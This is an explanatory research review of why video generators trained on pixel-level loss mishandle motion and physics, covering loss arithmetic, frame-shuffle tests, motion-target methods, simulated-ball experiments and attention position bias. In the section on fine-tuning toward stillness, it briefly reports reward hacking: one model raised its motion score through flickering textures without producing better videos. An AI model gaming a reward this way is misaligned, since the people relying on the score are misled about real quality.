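A model trained on mean squared error (MSE) can sometimes reduce its error more by correcting the contrast than by moving an object to the right place. For example, suppose the correct frame is 100 by 100 pixels and shows a white ball of 100 pixels on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If a model draws the ball in the wrong place, with no overlap, the 100 pixels where the ball should be and the 100 where it is are each wrong by 1, so the MSE is 200/10,000 = 0.02. If a model puts the ball in the right place but renders black as 0.15 and white as 0.85, every pixel is off by 0.15, and the MSE is 0.15² = 0.0225.

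Other mistakes in the same picture would cost even less:

| Mistake | MSE |
|---|---|
| Every pixel off by 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| White ball in the wrong place | 0.0200 |
| White ball missing | 0.0100 |
| White ball of a quarter the area in the wrong place | 0.0050 |
| Full-sized ball, only 0.2 brighter than the background, in the wrong place | 0.0008 |

Misplacing the low-contrast ball is the same physical mistake as misplacing the white one, but it produces only 1/25 as much error. Once the drawn ball no longer overlaps the correct position, its distance from that position doesn't matter, as with the overlap measures in Physics-IQ. Leaving the ball out produces half as much error as misplacing it, so a model that would misplace it more than half the time could lower its error by omitting it. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, argues that the standard loss gives no explicit incentive to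 preserve the amount of motion, so ordinary fine-tuning can lead to stable but inert videos.

Some motion errors do produce a large loss, however. If a camera pans across a brick wall and the model moves the wall in the wrong direction, most of the picture is wrong. The loss from such an error is hard to divide between appearance and motion, since the same wrong pixels belong to both. Chefer and colleagues hypothesise that colour and texture dominate the loss, and they test this by shuffling the frames of training videos.

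*SIFT* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) adds that noisy training videos still contain coarse motion. A model can therefore copy the motion from its input instead of working it out from the prompt. The ball example shows how much noise would prevent this. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model has to decide between two positions in a single frame. By the standard formula for telling two signals apart in noise, the best possible guess would be right 96% of the time at t = 0.2, when the blend is four-fifths noise. Even at t = 0.05 it would be right 65% of the time, and further frames would add more evidence. The model has to predict where the ball goes only in training examples that are almost pure noise, but generation starts from that kind of input.

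### What networks learn first

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) provides the best theoretical support for the claim that large errors shrink first. Wang and Pehlevan solved the training equations exactly for linear denoisers, which are models whose output is a weighted sum of their input plus a constant. They split the images into independent patterns of variation and found that the time a model needs to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's variance, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn.

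In more realistic networks, this rule is weaker or absent. When Wang and Pehlevan trained a fully connected network on small images of faces, patterns with a tenth of the variance took only two to three times as long to learn. In a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together, most patterns emerged at about the same time. Current video generators are mostly transformers, so neither result applies to them directly.

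The theory predicts that models learn large-scale structure early and small details late, whether the details concern appearance or motion. Coarse patterns, such as the outline of a face, have high variance, while fine texture has low variance and is learned last. A large object crossing the frame might therefore be easier to learn than the grain of a wooden table. The theory supports the argument that appearance comes first only for physical events that change few pixels or change them slightly, such as two dominoes touching.

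### What a perfect learner would do

The argument can't apply to a model that has reached the lowest possible loss. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, proved that a model with the right average direction at every point would turn random noise into samples from the data distribution, apart from a tiny amount of leftover noise. They also proved that training on individual pairs of video and noise, as in the formula above, leads to that average direction. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore produce each kind of video as often as it occurs in the data distribution.

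If the training distribution contains only footage of real events, a model that learned it perfectly would never generate a ball passing through a table. Given an opening clip that determines the outcome, the model would generate that outcome. Its videos would be physically correct even though the loss has no term for physics, because physically incorrect videos have zero probability in that distribution. Actual training footage also includes animation and edited shots, which is a limitation of the data rather than the loss.

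Weighting errors differently across the frame doesn't change this result. Even if a developer counted errors in the lower half of every frame a hundred times more heavily, the model would still need the correct average for every value in both halves to reach the lowest loss. Fixed weights matter only if the model can't get everything right and has to trade one error against another. The claim that pixel-level training favours appearance must therefore be about models that learn imperfectly and the order in which they learn.

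The claim is still relevant because every real generator is an imperfect learner. A generator that fitted its training set perfectly would be useless. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, analyse a closely related loss and explain that its exact minimum on a finite training set reproduces the training examples. Avoiding this would require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the data vary. In their theory and in experiments with images of faces, networks learn the general structure first and memorize individual examples much later, and the delay grows with the size of the training set. Useful models therefore depend on stopping training well before the minimum, and Lipman and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee correct physics at that point.

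Developers also cannot tell from the loss how far a model is from a perfect learner. Even a perfect learner has some error, because the same blend xₜ can come from different pairs of video and noise. The total loss is this unavoidable error plus the error a better model could remove, and for real video nobody knows how large the unavoidable part is. A generator might have little removable error left, and most of its physical mistakes might be in that remainder.

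### Averages and samples

An older criticism of squared error is that it makes predictions blurry. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) explains why this happens in models that predict a single future. When two outcomes are equally likely, as with the ball that hits a peg, their average minimizes the squared error, even if that average almost never occurs.

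If the white ball is equally likely to go left or right, a model that picks one side has an average MSE of 0.01. A model that draws a half-bright ball on each side is always wrong by 0.5 in 200 pixels, so its MSE is 0.005, half that of the definite prediction, even though the picture it draws is impossible.

Besides producing blur, a model trained to minimize squared error can fall well short of the lowest squared error possible. Mathieu and colleagues tested next-frame predictions on the moving parts of sports and action videos, using a measure that rises as squared error falls. Their model trained on squared error scored 27.6 decibels, while simply repeating the last frame scored 28.6, so the model's squared error was about a quarter higher. Its training had also counted the parts that stood still, which may explain some of the shortfall. A version trained on larger patches, with a penalty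 for blurred edges and a second network that tried to recognize generated frames, scored 31.5.

A diffusion model also learns averages, but it uses them as directions for generating a video, not as the finished video. *Transition Flow Matching* (2026) states that the loss is lowest when the model's prediction, u, equals the average of x₁ − x₀ over all the pairs of noise and data that could have produced the blend. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) describes generation as following the estimated direction from noise to data, usually in many small steps. Each step changes the blend, which changes the average.

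To see how this leads to a single outcome, replace the video with one number, −1 for left and +1 for right. For a blend x at time t, the average outcome is tanh(t·x/(1 − t)²), where tanh is a function that ranges from −1 to +1. If generation starts from a noise value of 0.5 and takes four equal steps, the numbers are:

| t | Blend x | Average outcome, given x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
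| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first the estimate is exactly halfway between left and right, as with the two ghostly balls. The small positive value in the noise then moves it to the right, whereas starting from −0.5 would move it to the left. Positive and negative noise values are equally likely, so half of the samples go each way.

Real generators do produce definite outcomes, but not always in the right proportions. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) gave six current models a picture of a ball on a symmetrical Y-shaped ramp and generated 32 videos with each. In at least 84% of each model's videos, the ball clearly left by one of the two exits. HappyHorse-1.0's usable videos split evenly between the exits, but those from WAN-2.7 and Veo 3.1 split about three to one. The imbalance was much worse with dice, where Veo 3.1 produced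 the same number in all 32 videos.

This lack of variety may come from guidance rather than from the loss. Many generators use guidance to push each step further toward the prompt than the trained estimate alone would. In the one model that let them adjust it, Sadeghi and colleagues found that weaker guidance made the outcomes more varied, although fewer videos had a result they could score. Because guidance changes the distribution the model learned in training, even a model that learned perfectly could produce outcomes in the wrong proportions.

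### When a lower loss means worse physics

The standard loss is a stand-in for likelihood, the probability that a model gives to real videos. *VAMPO* (Ge, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling robots with video models, argues that a better likelihood need not make predictions of motion more reliable. A predicted video can be coherent overall but leave a small gap between gripper and object, or show contact one frame late. Such an error can change whether the robot closes its gripper, and each wrong action can lead to others.

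The examples of the ball and the washed-out picture show that this mismatch is possible. The model with perfect contrast and a misplaced ball has an error of 0.02, lower than the 0.0225 of the model with poor contrast and a correctly placed ball. Yet the first model would be worse for a robot that has to catch the ball. Experiments are needed to determine how often real generators face such a trade-off.

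Ge and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its output. Their video model generated several predictions of the same future, and predictions closer to the recorded future earned higher rewards. Before this training, the robot completed an average of 4.28 tasks in a row in a simulated test with sequences of five tasks. The average rose to 4.35 with the retrained video model, and to 4.56 when they also retrained the part that chooses the robot's actions.

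These gains suggest that training with the standard loss left room to improve motion. They don't show that the loss's weighting by size and area was the cause, because the reward also compares whole latents and has no separate term for position or contact. Comparing latents worked better than comparing decoded pixels, which Ge and colleagues attribute to latents aligning more closely with the underlying motion.

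## What the training loss notices in practice

Chefer and colleagues tested whether the training loss responds to motion by measuring it before and after shuffling the frames of videos. They used a 4-billion-parameter generator and 35,000 videos from its training set. Before measuring the loss, they added noise to each video to match one of 100 denoising steps, chosen at random. Up to step 60, counting from pure noise, shuffling made almost no difference to the loss.

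The model settles a video's coarse motion during those steps. To see when this happens, researchers added noise to existing videos and had the model finish them from step 20, 60 or 80. From step 20, it produced an entirely different video. From step 60, it kept the original's coarse motion and layout, although the appearance could still change. From step 80, it kept the appearance too. This part of the evidence consists of examples rather than measurements over many videos. The generator's steps are unevenly spaced in noise, so step 60 does not mean that the video is 60% clean.

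Chefer and colleagues take both results as support for their claim that the loss favours appearance.

### An answer already in the input

In their June 2026 work on SIFT, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 captioned videos and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They added two settings, one with an unrelated prompt and one in which the model had to restore the order of shuffled frames.

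| Noisy input | Prompt | Correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | Matching | Original video | Baseline |
| Original video | Unrelated | Original video | Almost the same |
| Shuffled video | Matching | Shuffled video | Almost the same |
| Shuffled video | Matching | Original video | Much higher |

They attribute the pattern to what they call a "reconstruction shortcut". In training, the model copies the motion still visible in the noisy video, but in generation there is no motion to copy.

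The results fit this explanation well, but they don't show that the model has learned nothing about time. Suppose a ball occupies squares A, B and C in three successive frames, and the shuffled video shows C, A, B. With little noise, a model that cleans each frame separately and a model that has learned exactly how balls roll would both return C, A, B and make no error, because the correct answer is the shuffled video itself.

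The fourth setting has the same weakness. If the target is A, B, C, the output C, A, B is wrong in every frame. But in training, the model always saw each frame in its correct position, so nothing trained it to move frames around. The high loss mainly reflects how much the frames differ.

Near pure noise, a flat loss is uninformative for another reason. The best estimate there is the average of all videos that fit the caption. If the caption doesn't indicate when things happen, this average is the same for every frame, so reordering the frames doesn't change the squared error, and even a perfect model would have a flat loss. Frame order can help most at intermediate noise levels, where a model can use neighbouring frames to locate a blurred object.

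Wan's generated videos clearly depend on the prompt, so the model has learned to use prompts, yet an unrelated prompt hardly changed its loss. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't rule out knowledge that matters a great deal in generation, and a model can learn something from a very small difference in the loss.

Generated videos are direct evidence that the model has learned about time, because they would look shuffled if it had learned nothing about the order of frames. *FlowMo* (Shaulov, Hazan and colleagues, 2025) examined the same Wan model during generation. The scene's layout appeared in steps 0 to 4, and the motion mostly in steps 5 to 8. From about the fifth step, the model's predictions changed more unevenly from frame to frame in videos that viewers later rated incoherent than in coherent ones. Adjusting generation to reduce this unevenness made the motion more coherent without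 retraining. The predictions therefore contain usable information about motion, although smooth motion can still be physically wrong.

### Possible and impossible clips

A more specific test compares the loss on matched videos of possible and impossible events. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) used rendered clips of 12 kinds of scene, including colliding balls, a pendulum, waving cloth and moving shadows. Within each comparison, the objects, lighting and camera stayed the same, and only the impossible clip broke a physical law. The researchers added the same noise to both clips and counted an error whenever the impossible clip's loss was lower than or equal to the possible clip's. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

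The average error rates of the 12 models ranged from 43.6% to 60.8%. The version of Wan in the SIFT test averaged 48.0%, but its error rate was 20% for pendulums and 78% for flowing rivers. An error rate far above 50% suggests that the model cleans up the impossible clips more accurately than the possible ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that some implausible events are easier to model visually.

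The loss can therefore detect some violations of physics, but it also depends on how simple a clip is to reconstruct. The objection to the shuffle test applies here too, since the event is still visible in each noisy clip. An error rate near 50% means that the loss is lower for the possible clips only slightly more often than chance, but it doesn't show what the model would generate from noise.

### Predicting motion alongside appearance

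Chefer and colleagues' remedy, VideoJAM, makes the model predict motion as well as appearance. They represent motion as optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each pixel moves from one frame to the next. They convert the flow into a colour video, in which colour shows direction and opacity shows distance, so that the generator's existing autoencoder can compress it.

The model receives the noisy video and its noisy flow and estimates the clean version of both. This requires modifying only two layers, one at the input and one at the output. The new input weights start at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. Training then adjusts all of its weights to minimize the sum of the squared errors for the video and the flow. Chefer and colleagues used 3 million clips from the original training set, less than 3% of the total.

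During generation, the model predicts the flow along with the video. At each of the first 50 steps, a procedure called Inner-Guidance compares the model's estimates with and without the flow and pushes the video further toward the estimate made with the flow.

The VideoJAM paper tested its method on models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 128 prompts about movement. The scores below come from VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality.

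| Measure | 4B original | 4B with VideoJAM | 30B original | 30B with VideoJAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 75.2 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| Motion, combined | 78.3 | 93.7 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
| Amount of motion | 38.3 | 87.5 | 71.1 | 82.3 |
| Smoothness of motion | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |

The smaller model's motion score rose only because its videos contain more movement, as their smoothness fell slightly. But human raters preferred the new version's motion in 82.0% of comparisons and its visual quality in 77.3%. For the larger model, the figures were 72.7% and 74.2%. Motion therefore improved without reducing visual quality, which is evidence against the idea that a generator must trade one for the other.

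VideoJAM also made the loss much more sensitive to frame shuffling. That result is harder to interpret because shuffled frames produce erratic optical flow. If the measured loss includes the flow, it could rise even if the model's estimate of the picture is no more sensitive than before.

The comparison lacks a version that had the same extra training without optical flow, so the table alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the flow. Removing the flow only during generation made the results worse, and raters preferred the full method's motion in 80.2% of comparisons. But that model had learned to rely on the flow, so this test doesn't show how a model given the same extra training without flow would perform.

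Chefer and colleagues also acknowledge that their method contains no explicit physics. In one of their failures, a football changes direction before the player's foot touches it. Small or distant objects are another weakness. In their 256 by 256 pixel videos, the opacity reaches its limit at a movement of about 54 pixels between frames, so a movement of 2 pixels uses less than 4% of the range. A small movement therefore contributes little to the flow error, as it does to the pixel error.

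### Training from pure noise

SIFT removes the shortcut by training the model on videos it generates itself. A language model writes prompts that specify whether the camera, an object, both or neither should move. The generator starts from pure noise and takes three denoising steps, enough to establish the overall motion. Two classifiers then predict which of the four cases the result shows, and training adjusts the generator when the prediction doesn't match the prompt. Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary loss on some real videos to preserve visual quality.

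The method addresses a fault in which separate motions get mixed up. For example, the camera should circle a parked car, but in the generated video the car drifts too. In tests with 100 prompts, people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how well the motion followed physical laws. The method raised Wan's average rating from 2.79 to 4.24 when only the camera should move, and from 2.75 to 3.84 when only an object should. Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 selected videos raised the camera-only rating to 3.53 but lowered the object-only rating to 2.43.

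These gains don't show that the shortcut was the problem, because SIFT also changes what the model is rewarded for. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues separated the two changes by keeping the classifiers but starting from noisy real videos, which brought the shortcut back. When only the camera should move, an AI judge scored the full method 4.15 for physical plausibility and the version with the shortcut 3.55. When only an object should move, the scores were 4.00 and 3.65. This is the best evidence that the shortcut itself does harm, although it rests on 40 prompts and one AI judge.

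The classifiers don't check physical correctness. A ball that rolls toward a row of dominoes and stops too early still counts as a moving object in front of a still camera. Wang and colleagues concede that their four categories ignore the direction and size of movement.

### When the losses conflict

Adding a motion target can also damage a generator. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Video Physical Consistency via Role-aware Joint Training and Modality-decoupled Denoising*, trained Wan 2.1 to predict video along with extra motion signals. As the loss on those signals fell, the loss on the video began to rise. The picture collapsed after about 1,200 training steps.

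They attribute this partly to limited capacity, since the same network has to do more. They also describe what amounts to another shortcut. In training, the extra signals come from real videos, so the model can use them to work out the motion in the picture. In generation, it has to predict the signals itself, and its mistakes affect the following steps. VideoJAM trained a different model for longer without such a collapse, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

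The VPT method gives the video and each motion signal separate noise levels, so the model can't always rely on the signals being equally clear. It also gradually reduces the weight of the motion losses to zero. Besides optical flow, the model learns a map that marks each part of the scene as an agent, something the agent controls, a passive object or background. When somebody catches a baseball, for instance, the person is the agent, the glove is controlled and the ball is passive.

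Zheng and colleagues also rebuilt VideoJAM on Wan and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. In the table below, the amount of motion comes from VBench and the other columns from VideoPhy, which measures whether videos of interacting materials look physically plausible.

| Version of Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | Amount of motion | Plausibility, overall | Solids with solids | Solids with fluids | Fluids with fluids |
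|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| VideoJAM, rebuilt | 73.9 | 22.1 | 13.2 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| VPT | 70.8 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 30.1 |

This comparison partly supplies the control missing from the original VideoJAM study. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced motion, while VideoJAM increased it, so the optical flow probably does increase motion. Its effect on physics is much less clear. The overall plausibility score rose by less than one point, and results were better for fluids but much worse for solid objects that collide or touch.

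Zheng and colleagues have an interest in showing that their method is better, and they ran their experiments for 2,000 training steps, compared with 50,000 for the original 4-billion-parameter VideoJAM. The plausibility score may also undervalue extra motion. *MoAlign* (2025) shows, on the follow-up test VideoPhy-2, that a video that repeats its first frame gets a high plausibility score because nothing in it can move wrongly. A model that generates more motion at the same score may therefore have improved.

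One way to avoid the conflict is to leave the original generator unchanged. *Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation with a Simulation Dataset and Dual-Stream Optical-Flow Supervision* (2026) adds a separate branch that learns optical flow from simulated and real fluids. The paper reports more plausible pouring and sloshing without a loss of general quality.

### Fine-tuning toward stillness

*SHIFT* (March 2026) also found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced motion. It trained Stable Video Diffusion on about 4,000 clips and a version of Wan 2.2 on videos of deforming objects, using the standard loss for both.

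| Model | Appearance | Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion, original | 83.68 | 395.87 | 4.39 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 85.07 | 322.81 | 2.69 |
| Wan 2.2, original | 86.29 | 284.68 | 2.96 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 87.14 | 151.44 | 1.94 |

Both models' videos looked better but had much less motion. A developer who tracked only the Fréchet Video Distance would have concluded that the models had clearly improved, as expected given that measure's bias toward the content of frames.

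The result supports the claim that the standard loss doesn't prevent a model from losing motion. It doesn't show that the loss always produces stillness, because the original models were also trained with diffusion and produced more motion. The choice of clips and the limited set of fine-tuned weights may also have affected the result. Adding a motion target isn't guaranteed to fix the problem. Track4Gen, which adds a loss for tracking points through the video, raised the motion score of the fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion only from 2.69 to 2.84.

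*SHIFT* instead rewards the generator when the optical flow and the paths of tracked points in its videos resemble those in real videos. This kept the motion scores of Stable Video Diffusion and Wan 2.2 at 4.40 and 2.93, about where they had started. The method therefore preserved the models' existing motion but did not improve it.

In an ablation, Stable Video Diffusion was also trained with only the reward for short-term motion. Its combined VBench motion score rose from 85.89 to 91.01, but its appearance score fell and its Fréchet Video Distance rose to 502.60, which is worse. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to raise its score without making better videos. Flickering textures, for example, can count as motion.

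### Better motion on filmed tests

The main results for VideoJAM, SIFT, VPT and *SHIFT* come from viewers, AI judges and general measures of video quality, not from comparisons with filmed outcomes.

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LaMo*, changed the training loss, and their tests included PisaBench, which compares the motion of generated objects with a reference. Their added loss looks at how the average of all positions in the latent changes between nearby frames. If r is the size of the predicted change divided by the size of the real one, and θ is the angle between the two, the added loss is approximately

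(r − 1)² + 2r(1 − cos θ)

This loss is 1 for a prediction with no change (r = 0), however small the real change is, whereas the standard loss hardly penalizes a model for leaving out a small change. But the averaging discards most information about position. When a ball crosses a plain background, the average stays nearly the same wherever the ball is, so this loss barely depends on where the ball goes. A separate network supplies information about position during generation.

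With these additions, CogVideoX improved on PisaBench, VideoPhy and VideoPhy-2. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the average in the loss with a motion target for every position, the physics scores were lower than with their own method, so a more detailed motion target is not always better.

Other researchers leave the loss unchanged and give a trained generator a prediction of the motion. *MotionCore* (2026) calculates how rigid objects will move and passes the result to a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, whose weights stay fixed. This raised Wan's score on part of Physics-IQ Verified from 20.1 to 30.3. The generator could therefore depict more accurate events than it predicted on its own. CogVideoX scored 30.6 on the same scenes without such help.

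*Neural Voxel Dynamics* (2026) guided another version of Wan along predicted paths of motion. On CLEVRER, a set of simple computer-rendered collisions, the physics score rose from 0.114 to 0.478 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a tenth of the filmed Physics-IQ scenes, it rose only from 0.389 to 0.391. The predicted motion became less reliable after the first three seconds of the five-second test, which may explain why the guidance barely helped there.

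## Other explanations: the training data and the attention mechanism

Some of the methods that made generated motion more accurate left the loss alone, for instance by giving a finished generator a prediction of the motion. The loss may therefore be only part of the problem. A generator could also get physics wrong because its training footage doesn't cover the situation, or because the part of the transformer that relates one frame to another handles movement badly. These explanations predict different mistakes and different remedies:

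| Suspected cause | Where mistakes should be most common | What should help if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Events that change few pixels, even familiar ones | Counting motion errors separately |
| Training data | Unfamiliar events, even ones that fill the picture | More varied footage |
| Attention | Objects that move far across the picture, even in familiar ways | A weaker preference for nearby positions |

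### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

Outsiders usually can't tell which events are missing from a commercial generator's training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* by training their own models on simulated footage. The work first appeared in November 2024 and its models are tiny by current standards, but its design still makes it the clearest test of the data explanation.

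The simulator produced clips of coloured balls in a flat world ten units wide. A ball moved at constant speed, fell in a parabola, or collided with another ball. Diffusion models with 22 million to 310 million parameters learned from 30,000 to 3 million of these clips. In training, the balls had a radius of 0.7 to 1.5 units and a speed of 1 to 4. In tests outside these ranges, the balls could be smaller or larger, and slower than 0.8 or faster than 4.5. The models received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program compared the balls' speed in the generated frames with the simulator's values.

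For motion at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.012 inside the training range. The program made an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so the model was nearly perfect there. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. For a 90-million-parameter model, the error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The autoencoder wasn't the problem, since compressing and restoring the simulator's videos raised the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105.

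The loss account doesn't predict this pattern. A misplaced ball covers as many pixels at a speed of 5 as at a speed of 3, so a loss that gives too little weight to moving balls should lead to errors at both speeds. But these scenes are an easy case for the loss, because a plain ball on an empty background leaves the model little appearance to learn. In ordinary footage, the model has to learn far more visual detail along with the motion.

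### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also tested whether models can combine things they have seen separately. In a second simulator, balls, bars, jars and sticks fell and hit each other. Each clip contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing, and people marked the generated clips that looked physically implausible. These are the results for the largest model, with 456 million parameters:

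| Combinations in training | Training clips | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of clips grew along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Model size also mattered, since a model with 90 million parameters still produced implausible clips 24% of the time after training on all 60 combinations.

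The loss stayed the same throughout, so better data can improve physics without a new loss. But the same experiment also supports one step of the argument against the loss, that large differences in physics can go with modest differences in pixel error. When the number of training combinations rose from 6 to 60, the share of implausible clips among the new combinations fell by 85%. A standard measure of pixel accuracy rose from 25.5 to 27.3 decibels, which means squared error fell by only about a third.

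### Copying the nearest example

When given a speed absent from their training data, the models tended to change it to one they had been trained on. One training set contained only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. Given a ball at a speed between these ranges, the model sped it up or slowed it down toward one of them, although no force acted on the ball. When the gap between the training ranges was narrower, the model reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly.

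Another training set contained only fast balls, at speeds of 2.5 to 4, but included mirrored clips, so the balls moved in both directions. In the generated videos, a slow ball rolling to the right sometimes turned around just after the opening frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model matched the ball to a mirrored clip as the closest training example. Velocity alone can't explain that match, because a ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward ball in training and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. Something else, perhaps the ball's position, must have made the mirrored clip a closer match.

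To find out which features most influence this matching, Kang and colleagues trained models on two kinds of object and then tested them with the features swapped. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that received a red square immediately turned it into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests of colour against shape. After training on fast blue balls and slow red balls, a model kept a slow blue ball blue but made it much faster. From such comparisons, the researchers ranked colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape. The order of size and velocity is less certain, because the models handled new combinations of the two well and showed only a slight preference for size.

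### Why colour outranks velocity

The training data alone can't explain why the model favoured colour over shape. Every red object in the training clips was a ball and every blue one a square, so the rules "red things are round" and "objects keep their shape" made the same predictions for every clip and would have produced the same loss. Because the clips included no red squares or blue balls, the model had to rely on one rule or the other, but something in how it learned must have determined which.

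Kang and colleagues suspect that the model makes whichever change alters the picture least. Turning a red square 20 pixels wide into a ball of the same width changes only the corners, 86 of its 400 pixels, while turning it blue changes all 400. The researchers tested this by replacing the square with a ring, which has to change much more to become a ball. If the hole takes up half of the disc, filling it changes as many pixels as recolouring the ring. In this test, the model no longer always kept the original colour, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

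The ring result fits the explanation based on the loss, since squared error also grows with the number of changed pixels. It fits a second explanation equally well, that the network matches scenes by overall similarity and would do so under other losses too. Replacing the square changed both the network's input and the error the loss measured, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

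Models don't always prioritise colour when working with real footage. Lumiere turned the red pool table green, probably because of its training data, even though recolouring most of the picture produces a very large squared error. Motamed and colleagues saw this in prototyping experiments and didn't measure how often it happens, so it only illustrates the point. They expect larger and more diverse collections of video to improve models' physics. The simulated experiments support increasing diversity more than increasing size.

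A bias toward appearance also arises in networks that don't generate video. In *SemanticMoments*, Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied video encoders, which turn a clip into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar clips. They built 250 sets of three clips: a reference, a clip with the same motion but a different subject, setting, style or viewpoint, and a clip that looked like the reference but had different motion. Existing encoders often failed to find the clip with the matching motion.

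The bias affected encoders trained to name actions, to match videos with text, or to fill in missing parts. Huberman and colleagues blame both the data and the training objectives. Pixel-level training is therefore not the only cause of such a bias, although it may still be the main one in video generators.

### Building motion into the network

In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Kang's simulator again with a different kind of network. Their system, Latent Dynamics Reasoning (LDR), describes each frame by the positions and extents of its visual features. It calculates velocity and acceleration from the first three frames by subtraction. A small network predicts only how the acceleration will change, and fixed formulas calculate the next positions.

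For example, if a feature is at 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 in the first three frames, its velocity is 0.6 per frame and its acceleration is 0. Unless the network predicts a change, the next position is 2.8. The same calculation works at speeds that never occurred in training.

The researchers trained LDR and a standard diffusion model only on clips inside the training range. They also trained a version of LDR that predicted the next positions directly, without the formulas. The table shows the position errors outside the training range, with a separate model for each kind of motion:

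| Motion | Standard diffusion model | LDR without the formulas | LDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.705 | 0.297 | 0.046 |
| Parabola | 0.459 | 0.191 | 0.040 |
| After a collision | 0.333 | 0.521 | 0.104 |
| Bouncing | 0.243 | 0.439 | 0.075 |
| Growing or shrinking | 0.246 | 0.109 | 0.046 |

LDR's training loss differs from the diffusion model's, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the network's effect. Comparing the two versions of LDR is more informative. On the same data, removing the formulas raised the average error outside the range from 0.057 to 0.273. A network can therefore avoid failure despite narrow training data if its structure suits the problem.

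LDR's structure builds in much of the correct motion, though. It needs no learned correction for constant speed or constant acceleration, and its error there was 11 to 15 times smaller than the diffusion model's. For bouncing and motion after collisions, where the network has to learn when the motion changes, its error was only about three times smaller. The advantage also depends on resolution. When one model learned all five kinds of motion, LDR's error outside the training range was about a ninth of the diffusion model's at 256 by 256 pixels, but half of it at 128 by 128. Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues haven't tested the method on real scenes.

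### A preference for nearby positions

The attention explanation concerns the transformer, which most current generators use. A transformer divides the latent into positions, each covering a small patch of the picture. Through self-attention, every position collects information from the others, taking more from those that match it well. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. A separate mechanism, cross-attention, connects the positions to the words of the prompt.

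Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, examined both mechanisms in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They chose it because the 14-billion-parameter version did no better at physics. Their main example was a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. In the early denoising steps, the cross-attention to the word "basketball" highlighted several possible places for the ball in each frame. By about step 5 of 50, only one place per frame remained. Switching off a small group of cross-attention heads made the ball's path collapse, while switching off many others left it nearly unchanged.

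The researchers trace the failures to the way self-attention encodes position. Wan uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers by an angle proportional to their position. For two identical pairs that are Δ positions apart, the match is proportional to

cos(λθΔ)

where θ sets how fast the pair rotates and λ is normally 1. For the fastest pairs, θ is 1 radian, so the match falls from 1 to 0.54 at a distance of one position, which is 16 pixels in Wan. Slower pairs lose less. On average, each position favours the same place in other frames, even if the ball should have moved on.

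In one failed video, the ball bounced in mid-air and then stopped. At step 2, the leading candidate for the ball's position in one of the later frames was low. By step 3, the ball's position in an earlier frame was nearly fixed, and a higher position close to it had become the leading candidate in the later frame. An early mistake in a few frames can thus put the ball in the wrong place in the others.

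To weaken this effect, the researchers set λ to 0.70 for height and width during the first five steps. The match at a distance of one position then falls only to 0.76 for the fastest pairs. People who didn't know which version had made each video judged 343 videos per version, one for each prompt in VideoPhy. The table shows the share that they found physically plausible:

| Version of Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | Usual position encoding | Weakened preference |
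|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 29.5% | 39.9% |
| Original weights, more detailed prompts | 44.3% | 58.9% |
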